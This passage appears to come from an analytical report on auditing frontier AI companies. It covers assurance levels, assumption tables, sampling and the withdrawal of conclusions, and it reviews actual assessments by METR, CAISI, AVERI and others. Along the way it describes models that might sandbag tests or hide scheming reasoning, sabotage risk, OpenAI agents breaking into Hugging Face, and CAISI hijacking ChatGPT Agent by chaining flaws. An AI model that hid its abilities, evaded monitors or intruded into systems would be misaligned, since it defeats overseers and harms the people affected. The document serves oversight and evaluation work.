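| C: an ordinary AAL-2 audit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging the scores would be worse, because all three audits would look equal and strong access could make up for a conflict of interest. The weakest-element rule separates audit C from the others, but it doesn't distinguish A from B, and it gives a company no credit for providing more than the level requires.

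Which audit is best depends on the claim. A would probably be most useful to an insurer who wants to know whether one model still has a dangerous ability that training was meant to remove. B would be more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the company's public systems became more dangerous over time. Neither could safely use A to judge whether the company follows its release policy, because the auditor spent her three weeks with the model, not with the people who approve releases.

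A profile of separate scores would preserve these differences. Audit A's profile could be "access 3, time 1, breadth 1, independence 3", and the insurer could ignore breadth because her question concerns one model. But four scores with four possible values each allow 256 profiles, and a hurried buyer may well add up the scores. Companies would also advertise their best score. The profile should therefore accompany the overall level, which would still follow the weakest-element rule.

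Even a profile describes the auditor's resources better than it describes what she checked. In audit A, the company might have given her the weights of a different model from the one it sells. She could spend all three weeks examining the wrong model, or use one of those days to compare its answers with the public product's. Her access and time would be the same either way, but only the comparison would test the assumption that she had the right model.

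Defining levels by the assumptions that auditors have tested would address this more directly. It would also let each level include simple methods that help. Whistleblower rewards and short-notice inspections currently belong to AAL-4, alongside chip testing and advanced cryptography, but an AAL-2 auditor could arrange the rewards and inspections without new technology. A reward could lead an engineer to tell the auditor about the hidden coding agent, which months of sampling might have missed.

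## Stating the assumptions in a report and withdrawing a conclusion when they fail

An insurer can question an auditor's assumptions only if the report lists them, and can rely on the conclusion only while those assumptions remain true. Suppose the company with the safety committee claims that its chatbot gives no meaningful help with novel cyberattacks, and that it followed its release procedure for all 12 deployments in the year to 30 June. Under that procedure, specialists test each new version for cyberattack skills, and the committee approves it before any customer can use it.

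### What a report has to contain

*Frontier AI Auditing* puts scope first in its list of what a report should contain. The auditor names the risks she assessed and anything she excluded, and says whether she excluded it because she lacked the resources, thought it irrelevant or was refused access. Readers should respond differently to each reason. If she left out theft of the model's weights because she ran out of time, an insurer can pay for more time. If the company refused to let her into the data centre, the insurer should ask what is wrong there.

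The report then gives the level of assurance, the conclusions, and the auditor's reservations, reasoning and recommended fixes. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. The paper also suggests that lead auditors might sign their findings, because a similar rule has improved results in financial auditing.

That list omits validity conditions, although the paper requires them elsewhere. These are the stated facts that must stay true for a conclusion to hold, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. They should appear next to the conclusion, because people will quote it without reading an appendix.

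AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires more than disclosure. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how its results are presented.

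SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, says it applies the standard by disclosing in its reports which model configurations it had for each test and for how long. If its access or time was insufficient, it says so publicly and describes the likely effect on its judgment of the risk. In the chatbot's case, an auditor might write, "We asked for four weeks with the filters switched off and received six days. We may have missed attacks that take longer to develop." This would be much more useful to a reader than "our work was subject to time constraints".

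A report should also state who ran the tests. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which several national AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and impersonation, and its staff are credited as co-authors of the report, but no document shows them running the models. A reader who saw their names might assume they could vouch for the scores. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues more broadly that an evaluation's results depend on many non-technical details of its context and design.

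### What an auditor could sign at each level

The auditor must first define the company's terms. She might call an attack novel if it exploits a flaw that nobody has published. She might call help meaningful if testers with the chatbot complete at least twice as many practice attacks as similar testers with only a search engine. She should fix these definitions before she sees any results. Otherwise, if the testers completed five attacks with the chatbot and three without it, the company would have a reason to argue for "twice as many", and a critic for "any more at all".

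At AAL-1, after three weeks, she could sign this:

> In three weeks of tests through the API, we found no evidence that version 4.2 of the chatbot gives meaningful help with novel cyberattacks. The company states that it followed its release procedure for all 12 deployments. We did not check this statement and give no conclusion on it.

At AAL-2, after several months:

> We reproduced a sample of the company's own cyberattack tests and ran further tests ourselves. In these tests, version 4.2, with the settings in use on 30 June, gave no meaningful help with novel cyberattacks. We examined six of the 12 deployments, picked at random, and found that the company followed its release procedure for all six. We did not examine the other six.

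At AAL-3, after watching the company throughout the year:

> Version 4.2 of the chatbot gives no meaningful help with novel cyberattacks while the attached conditions hold. We observed all 12 deployments as they happened, and the company followed its release procedure for each. Our monitoring found no other deployments.

Of the three auditors, only the AAL-3 auditor endorses the company's second claim as written. The AAL-1 auditor repeats the claim without endorsing it. This is honest but risky, because a hurried reader may take anything in an audit report as a finding. She could reasonably omit the claim and list the release procedure among her exclusions.

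### The deployments nobody examined

Suppose the company broke its procedure once, by releasing an update before the committee had met. A random sample of three deployments has a 3 in 12 chance of including that update, so the auditor would miss it 75 per cent of the time. A sample of six would miss it 50 per cent of the time.

| Deployments examined, all without a breach | Chance of missing a single breach | What the auditor can claim with 95% confidence |
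|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | The company broke the procedure at most six times |
| 6 | 50% | At most three times |
| 9 | 25% | At most once |
| 12 | 0% | Never, if the list is complete |

The company could therefore have ignored its procedure half the time, and the auditor could still have found three clean deployments. An auditor who wrote "based on our sample, the company followed its release procedure" would hide this possibility by leaving out the sample size and the total number of deployments. The AAL-2 wording above includes both and does not cover the six deployments she did not examine.

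Sampling saves a lot of work when a company has thousands of invoices, but very little when it has 12 deployments. If each deployment takes two days to check, examining the six outside the sample would add 12 working days to an audit that already lasts months. An AAL-2 auditor should probably examine them, and could then write "all 12 deployments" in the report.

If her sample of six does include the early release, she should qualify her conclusion and examine the other six.

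### The assumptions behind the AAL-2 conclusion

The auditor can set out her assumptions in a table like this one, which belongs to the AAL-2 audit.

| What she assumes | Why the conclusion needs it | How she checked | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use the model she tested | Otherwise her results describe a different model | Compared the answers of both on three dates | A new version, or answers that stop matching |
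| The filters, instructions and tools are those in use on 30 June | A change could make the same model more dangerous | Compared the live settings with those in her tests | A new tool, a weaker filter or new instructions |
| The model does not hide its abilities in tests | She would underestimate the help it gives | Searched its internals for signs of sandbagging | Evidence that it behaves differently in real use |
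| Her testers got close to the most that an attacker could | A weak test misses real abilities | Two specialists worked for six weeks | Someone publishes a much better technique |
| The committee's minutes are genuine | False dates could hide an early release | Compared them with release logs and interviews | Evidence that someone altered the minutes or logs |
| The list of 12 deployments is complete | She drew her sample from it | Did not check | Discovery of a thirteenth deployment |

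The last row may be the most useful, because it shows the insurer which check to ask for next. An auditor will be tempted to leave such rows out, since "did not check" looks bad in a million-dollar report.

Every event in the right-hand column should be something a person or a program could notice. For example, an engineer can check in a minute whether the company has raised the filter's limit above 50. "The chatbot becomes less safe" would be useless as a condition, because finding that out would require another audit.

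The events also call for different responses. If the company releases version 4.3, the auditor can mark her conclusion about version 4.2 as out of date, because it was still right when she signed it. If someone forged the minutes, she never had good evidence that the company followed its procedure, so she has to withdraw that conclusion retroactively and tell the people who relied on it. SecureBio publishes corrections when it discovers errors in its reports or changes its opinion.

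### What the public summary can leave out

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could see a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a standardised summary of the scope, level and conclusions.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default but allows exceptions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls these exceptions "selective disclosure". Evaluators may hold back test questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons, and methods for getting round a model's safeguards. Publishing them could help criminals, and the questions could end up in a future model's training data, which would spoil the test.

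In the chatbot's case, the auditor could withhold the names of customers, the filter's exact limit, and the requests that came closest to producing a working attack. She should disclose that she left six deployments unexamined and that she got six days with the filters off instead of four weeks. These facts would not help an attacker, and they affect how far a reader should trust her.

The company will often disagree about where to draw this line. SecureBio shows its reports to developers before publication so they can identify confidential business information, but developers cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which the developer has a narrow right to redact and the evaluator keeps editorial control.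 *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending disputes to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

Suppose one of the 12 deployments was for a defence ministry, and its existence is secret. If the auditor dropped it and wrote that the company followed its procedure for "all 11 deployments", her summary would be false. She could instead write that her public conclusion covers only the deployments she is free to describe, which might make readers curious but would not mislead them.

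A public summary also needs more than the scope, level and conclusions. "AAL-2: no meaningful help with novel cyberattacks" has no date or version, so the company could keep quoting it for years. The paper says elsewhere that publicly shared findings need to list the assumptions that let the examined parts represent the whole company. The summary should therefore include the table of assumptions, shortened if necessary, and an expiry date.

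The paper would let the company write the summary as long as the auditor attests that it is fair. Where publication is appropriate, SecureBio issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. That seems safer, because a company can mislead readers by how it selects and orders true statements.

### A new tool in week six

Six weeks after the auditor signs the AAL-2 report, the company leaves the model's weights unchanged but gives the chatbot a tool that runs code and contacts other computers. Before, the chatbot could only write attack code, and a user had to run it and report what went wrong. With the tool, the chatbot can run the code itself, read the error message and try again.

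| Statement | After the new tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot that customers use gives no meaningful help with novel cyberattacks | Lapses | Nobody has tested it with the tool |
| Version 4.2, with the settings of 30 June, gave no such help in the tests | Stands | It describes past tests of a stated configuration |
| The filter blocks requests for attack code | Lapses until the auditor checks it | The filter reads messages to and from users, and may not read commands to the tool |
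| The company followed its procedure for the six deployments she examined | Stands | The tool cannot change what happened before 30 June |

The insurer wants to know whether the first statement is true, but the auditor wrote only the second. The insurer inferred the first from it by assuming that customers were still using the settings of 30 June, which stopped being true in week six.

Adding the tool may also have breached the release procedure. If the company's policy counts a new tool as a deployment, the committee should have approved it, and the next audit should check whether the committee did. If the policy covers only new models, the company didn't break any rule by adding the tool without asking anyone. The conclusion about the procedure is then still correct, but the procedure has a serious gap.

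How quickly anyone notices the change depends on the level. The AAL-1 audit is over, so the auditor will probably learn about the tool from the news, if at all. The AAL-2 auditor might still be comparing the public chatbot's answers with those of the model she tested. That comparison could easily miss the tool, so the company has to tell her or she has to monitor the settings. At AAL-3, automated monitoring should detect the change at once.

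She doesn't have to repeat the whole audit. She could test the chatbot with the tool for two weeks, check whether the filter covers the tool's commands, and keep her findings about the minutes and the six deployments. If the chatbot still gives no meaningful help, she can reissue the conclusion with the new settings and a new date.

### Expiry dates and live certification

The simplest protection against outdated conclusions is to give them an expiry date. An auditor might state that her chatbot finding is valid for 90 days. An expiry date works even if nobody is monitoring the company, so it especially suits AAL-1, whose conclusions the paper describes as having a "short half-life". But the date is a crude guess about when something will change. In this case the 90-day finding would be wrong for almost seven weeks before it expired, and a one-year certificate would be wrong for 46 of its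 52 weeks.

Live certification ties the conclusion to its assumptions rather than to an expiry date. The company or its auditor keeps a current record of each assumption, and when a material change occurs, the certificate is automatically flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects companies to warn auditors of changes in advance. It makes sense to set an expiry date as well, because it covers changes that the monitoring misses.

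The word "downgraded" could easily cause confusion. If the auditor downgraded the company's certificate from AAL-2 to AAL-1 because of the new tool, a reader would think that someone had spent three weeks testing the chatbot with the tool, when nobody has spent even a day on it. The auditor should suspend only the affected conclusion and leave the levels of the others unchanged, so that the certificate reads "cyberattacks: suspended on 11 August; release procedure: AAL-2".

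Readers also need to find out when an auditor withdraws a conclusion, since an insurer who downloaded the report in week two won't receive a new copy in week six. The paper proposes a public tracker run by an oversight body. It would show each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, and be updated after material changes. Until one exists, auditors could print a web address in every report so readers can check which conclusions still stand.

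Information security already has something similar. A company certified under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has to maintain its controls continuously and correct weaknesses when conditions change. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year to check. In European aviation, a company has to apply to amend its approval if changes in its organisation or activities mean it no longer meets the requirements.

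A three-year certificate works in information security because ISO 27001 is about how a company manages risk. A company can replace all its servers and keep the certificate, provided it assessed the risks of the new ones in the way it promised. The conclusion about the release procedure is also about how a company manages risk, and might reasonably last a year. The conclusion about cyberattacks concerns one product with particular settings, so a certificate for it can be out of date the next day. An AI company with a certificate only for its procedures might still advertise it as though it covered the product.

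### How often to look again

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends matching the frequency of reviews to how fast each part of a company changes.

| What changes | When auditors review it | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, incident response | Once or twice a year | Interview the committee and read its minutes |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | At each event | Check the tests and the approval for version 4.3 |
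| Settings, the model's behaviour, how people use it | Continuously, by automated monitoring | Raise an alert when someone adds a tool or weakens a filter |

The paper says that risk, uncertainty and the level of assurance should also affect the frequency. For example, governance usually changes slowly, but if the head of the safety committee resigns in protest three weeks after an annual review, an auditor shouldn't wait for the next one to ask why.

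Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident or material change. They accept periodic reviews with follow-up after such events only as an interim arrangement. Illinois' SB 315 instead requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the relevant section of the law. A yearly audit is frequent enough for the safety committee, but on its own it could leave the new tool unexamined for most of a year.

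### Which changes are material

All of these arrangements depend on knowing which changes are material, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus on this for AI. Financial auditors can start with a sum of money when judging materiality, but when an AI company rewrites one line of a chatbot's instructions, the change may have no important effect or may stop the chatbot from refusing requests.

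The auditor could measure the effect of each change by rerunning a fixed set of tests, and start a review if the score rises by more than an agreed amount. The paper cites a 2025 report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that takes a related approach, using changes in behaviour to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

Such thresholds are hard to set because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, the same input can produce different outputs by chance. Suppose an unchanged model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 100 hacking tasks. If the auditor ran the set twice, the second score would be at least four points higher than the first about one time in five. A threshold of four points would cause many unnecessary reviews, while a much higher one would miss real changes.

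Small changes can also add up, so the auditor should compare every new version with the one she audited. Suppose ten updates each raise the score by one point, taking the model from solving 10 tasks to solving 20. If she compared each version only with the one before, the change would never reach a four-point threshold.

Some material changes happen outside the company. If a stranger publishes a new way to get past the chatbot's filter, the conclusion about cyberattacks may no longer hold, even though the company hasn't changed the product. The certificate would still remain in force under a rule that treated only product changes as material.

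A better definition, based on the table of assumptions, is that a change is material to a conclusion if it could make one of the assumptions behind that conclusion false. By this definition, the new tool is material to the conclusion about cyberattacks but not to the one about past deployments, while the reverse is true of the discovery of forged minutes. Someone still has to judge how weak a filter must become before it counts as a different filter, but the auditor can decide this before the change happens, when nobody yet knows whom the decision will favor.

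If the threshold for suspending a certificate after a change is too low, the auditing never stops. A company that changed its chatbot 150 times a year and needed a three-week AAL-1 audit each time would need 450 weeks of audit work a year, and the chatbot would change eight or nine more times during each audit. Buyers would also learn to ignore a certificate that was suspended every few days. If the threshold is too high, the certificate stays in force after its conclusion has stopped being true, and the company has a strong incentive to describe its changes as minor.

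Automatic suspension could make the chatbot less safe. Suppose an engineer finds a hole in the filter that she can close in an hour, but any change to the filter suspends the certificate that the company's largest customer requires. Her manager may prefer to leave the hole open until the auditor is available. The auditor could prevent this by letting changes meant only to tighten a safeguard take effect at once, with the conclusion staying in force while the auditor checks them. The check is still needed because a change that makes the filter block more requests in English may also, by mistake, stop it from reading requests in French.

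## Which levels actual assessments of AI companies reach

Outside groups have examined several frontier AI companies and published enough about their methods for readers to compare their work with the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The placements below are based on that comparison, not on labels the assessors chose. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, so it evidently places all earlier assessments at that level or below. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI companies.

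### METR's ten weeks on Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report describes itself as practice for duties that Anthropic's own safety policy might impose in future.

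METR reviewed the argument between 20 August and 28 October 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and samples of data from earlier tests, and answered questions in writing and on calls. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's tests would have caught a model that recognised them, or one that had bad motives and never wrote them down. METR considered this unlikely for models with such limited abilities.

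METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. Another was that nobody had penalised it for writing down thoughts about scheming, which might have taught it to keep them out of its written reasoning. This checklist is close to the table of assumptions that a good audit report should contain, but METR could publish only the questions, not the answers or even whether Anthropic had confirmed each point.

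At least one of Anthropic's answers needed correcting. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had simply filed the completed checklist would have relied on a doubtful assumption, even though the staff who gave the first answer presumably believed it.

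To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other staff privately, but it had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five of the relevant staff had known something that contradicted the company's answers, a single interview with a randomly chosen person would have had an 80 per cent chance of missing it, and ten such interviews about an 11 per cent chance.

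METR takes no payment for such work, as its *Featured Research* confirms. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked the review before publication and changed nothing.

The review fits AAL-1. METR took many of Anthropic's statements on trust. For example, it couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown between models. METR's own measurements of the models came from earlier work. Reading an unredacted safety argument is a feature of AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor would also have verified most of the argument's steps against evidence they had gathered themselves.

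Accountants would probably have used a negative conclusion for work of this depth. METR gave a positive one with a condition, agreeing that the risk was very low "based on the evidence and reasoning presented in the report". The executive summary omits those words, so anyone who quotes only the summary presents METR's opinion on Anthropic's evidence as an opinion on the models themselves.

### Later reviews of company risk reports

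In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed the version of 11 February, then a revised version of 3 March, and promised another review if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinion. Each opinion applied to a dated document, a simple and effective validity condition. As evidence, METR (2026) lists five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is again AAL-1 work, since most of the evidence came from the company's own account of itself.

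In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report's section on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also draws on evidence from the March review, including Anthropic's written answers. A wrong answer in March could therefore have affected this review too.

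METR also ran a pilot across several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve this industry-wide publication, although companies had that right for some of METR's earlier evaluation reports. But METR warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Two tests of a single product

Government institutes test models under voluntary agreements. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to share their models* noted that the memoranda were not binding.

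OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one of the resulting tests. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user, and studied how it worked. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. With them, an attacker could control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on any other website the user had logged into.

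CAISI at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to attackers. It then got round those defences by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. If the team had stopped a little earlier, it might have reported that the flaws posed no danger. A clean result from a test like this means little unless the report states how long the testers worked and what they tried.

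A working attack needs much less explanation, because anyone who repeats it can see that the product is vulnerable. The test still resembles AAL-1 at most. CAISI examined one product, and its work provides no assurance about how OpenAI decides what to release. OpenAI also wrote the published account, although it had little reason to invent security flaws in its product.

In August 2026, AVERI, the institute behind the AAL proposal, published a very different kind of assessment, an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI used unpublished prompts from a standard safety test. After AVERI and Google had both approved the code, the encrypted prompts and model weights entered a sealed computing environment at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade AVERI's run.

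Google therefore couldn't train the model on the questions, and AVERI didn't need a copy of the weights. The pilot used hardware attestation, one of the AAL-4 methods, for a test that otherwise looks like part of an AAL-1 audit. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no safety score. An insurer can learn from the pilot that the method works on a commercial model, but not whether that model is safe.

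### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research then went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. The investigators planned to spend two days at the offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six. They took no payment and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

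OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms. The investigators could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they reported no such removals beyond those marked in the text.

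The evidence was much better than in METR's 2025 review. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it added a set of 1,196, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board where the agents coordinated. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

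Comparing the two records is a practical way to check whether the evidence is complete. However, both records came from OpenAI, and the investigators had no direct access to the systems that produced them. The comparison could reveal missing transcripts, but not a message missing from both records. The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved.

The investigators had far too much material to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators caught several of the agents' errors and could not rule out that the agents had lied. They reported this limitation, so a sceptical reader can discount the findings that depend most on the agents' analysis.

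The investigation doesn't fit the scale well. The raw logs and conversations with nine researchers would suit AAL-2, but six days on one incident is too short and too narrow even for AAL-1. The investigation supports fairly detailed conclusions about the agents' behaviour. It gives customers no assurance about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, because the parties agreed to leave that out.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

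From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

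METR's access led it to a higher estimate than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published, because METR included models the company had not yet released. METR also learned of informal staff polls in which some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. It treated these as very weak evidence, since people had answered with little effort and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

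But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to Infobae, METR admitted that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

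His reason is plausible and may be good for safety. The two readings of "level of assurance" also give different results here. METR's confidence rests on eleven weeks of internal data, while a sceptical outsider has to rely on METR's description of that data and METR's reputation. If a level records the outsider's confidence, heavy redaction lowers it, even though the auditor did the same work.

METR's report measured a speed but did not compare it with Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared her colleagues' report with the policy and thought Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. In a full audit, the auditor would formally conclude whether Anthropic had passed the threshold, because a full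 audit by definition includes checking a company against its own policy.

| Assessment | Strongest element | Weakest element | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | The unredacted safety argument | Many company statements unchecked | AAL-1 |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Skilled attacks on a real product | Nothing about the organisation | AAL-1 at most |
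| AVERI on a Google model, 2026 | Protection of both sides' secrets | No published result | None for the public |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | Raw logs and a completeness check | Six days on one incident | None, though the evidence suits AAL-2 |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, 2026 | Internal data and interviews | One question, with key evidence redacted | AAL-1, with access nearer AAL-2 |

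### What Anthropic has agreed with embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

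Later that month, Anthropic announced its terms with METR. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that six METR employees receive company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing the redacted content.

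METR could use these terms for an AAL-2 audit, comparing what staff say with internal records and repeating some of the company's tests. The arrangement also avoids a weakness that AAL-2 would allow, because METR takes no payment from the company. Since the terms exclude customer data, an auditor would have to rely on summaries that Anthropic prepared for some questions, such as how often criminals misuse the chatbot.

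An assessment under the same terms could not reach AAL-3. That level requires white-box access to all models, several years of monitoring, and an oversight body that can inspect the auditors. White-box access would be hard to provide while keeping the architecture secret. Anthropic also chose its evaluator.

METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the part of a risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A company's right to approve publication can distort the public record even if every published review is accurate. If six of ten reviews are favourable and the company blocks two of the four unfavourable ones, readers will see six favourable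 reviews out of eight and think the company is doing better than it is.

### What OpenAI has agreed with four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo Research published.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers without safeguards detecting it | Restrictions on publishing what staff say |
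| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a wider study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's engagement is the most substantial of those with a stated length. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training data, unreleased models and records of behaviour that monitors have flagged. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove evidence that is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce's engagement lasts six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027.

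Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two days in October. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo can't get the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

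Even without this rule, a careful auditor would look for corroboration, because engineers can be mistaken. But interviews are most useful when they contradict the company's official account, and the rule lets the company decide whether to confirm the contradiction. The company's attestation is also a representation, the kind of evidence that interviews are supposed to test.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the assessors can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two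 of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. This is reasonable for a first phase, which no law required OpenAI to start, but it doesn't change the level of assurance that the present terms can support.

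Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy than to auditing, because an audit must serve users other than the party responsible for the work. Its independence is also doubtful. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic expects its evaluators to hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it, so Anthropic's investment would apparently disqualify Goodfire from evaluating Anthropic's models.

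Together, the four engagements cover much of OpenAI's technical work, but they don't amount to an AAL-2 audit, which needs a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. At the invented company with the safety committee, assessors could complete all four engagements without reading the committee's minutes. Apollo's assessment might reach AAL-2 depth on its four claims about subversion, but it would provide no assurance about release decisions.

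### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Interviews are good evidence only if staff feel free to speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Journal's sources, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

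Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had raised concerns about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

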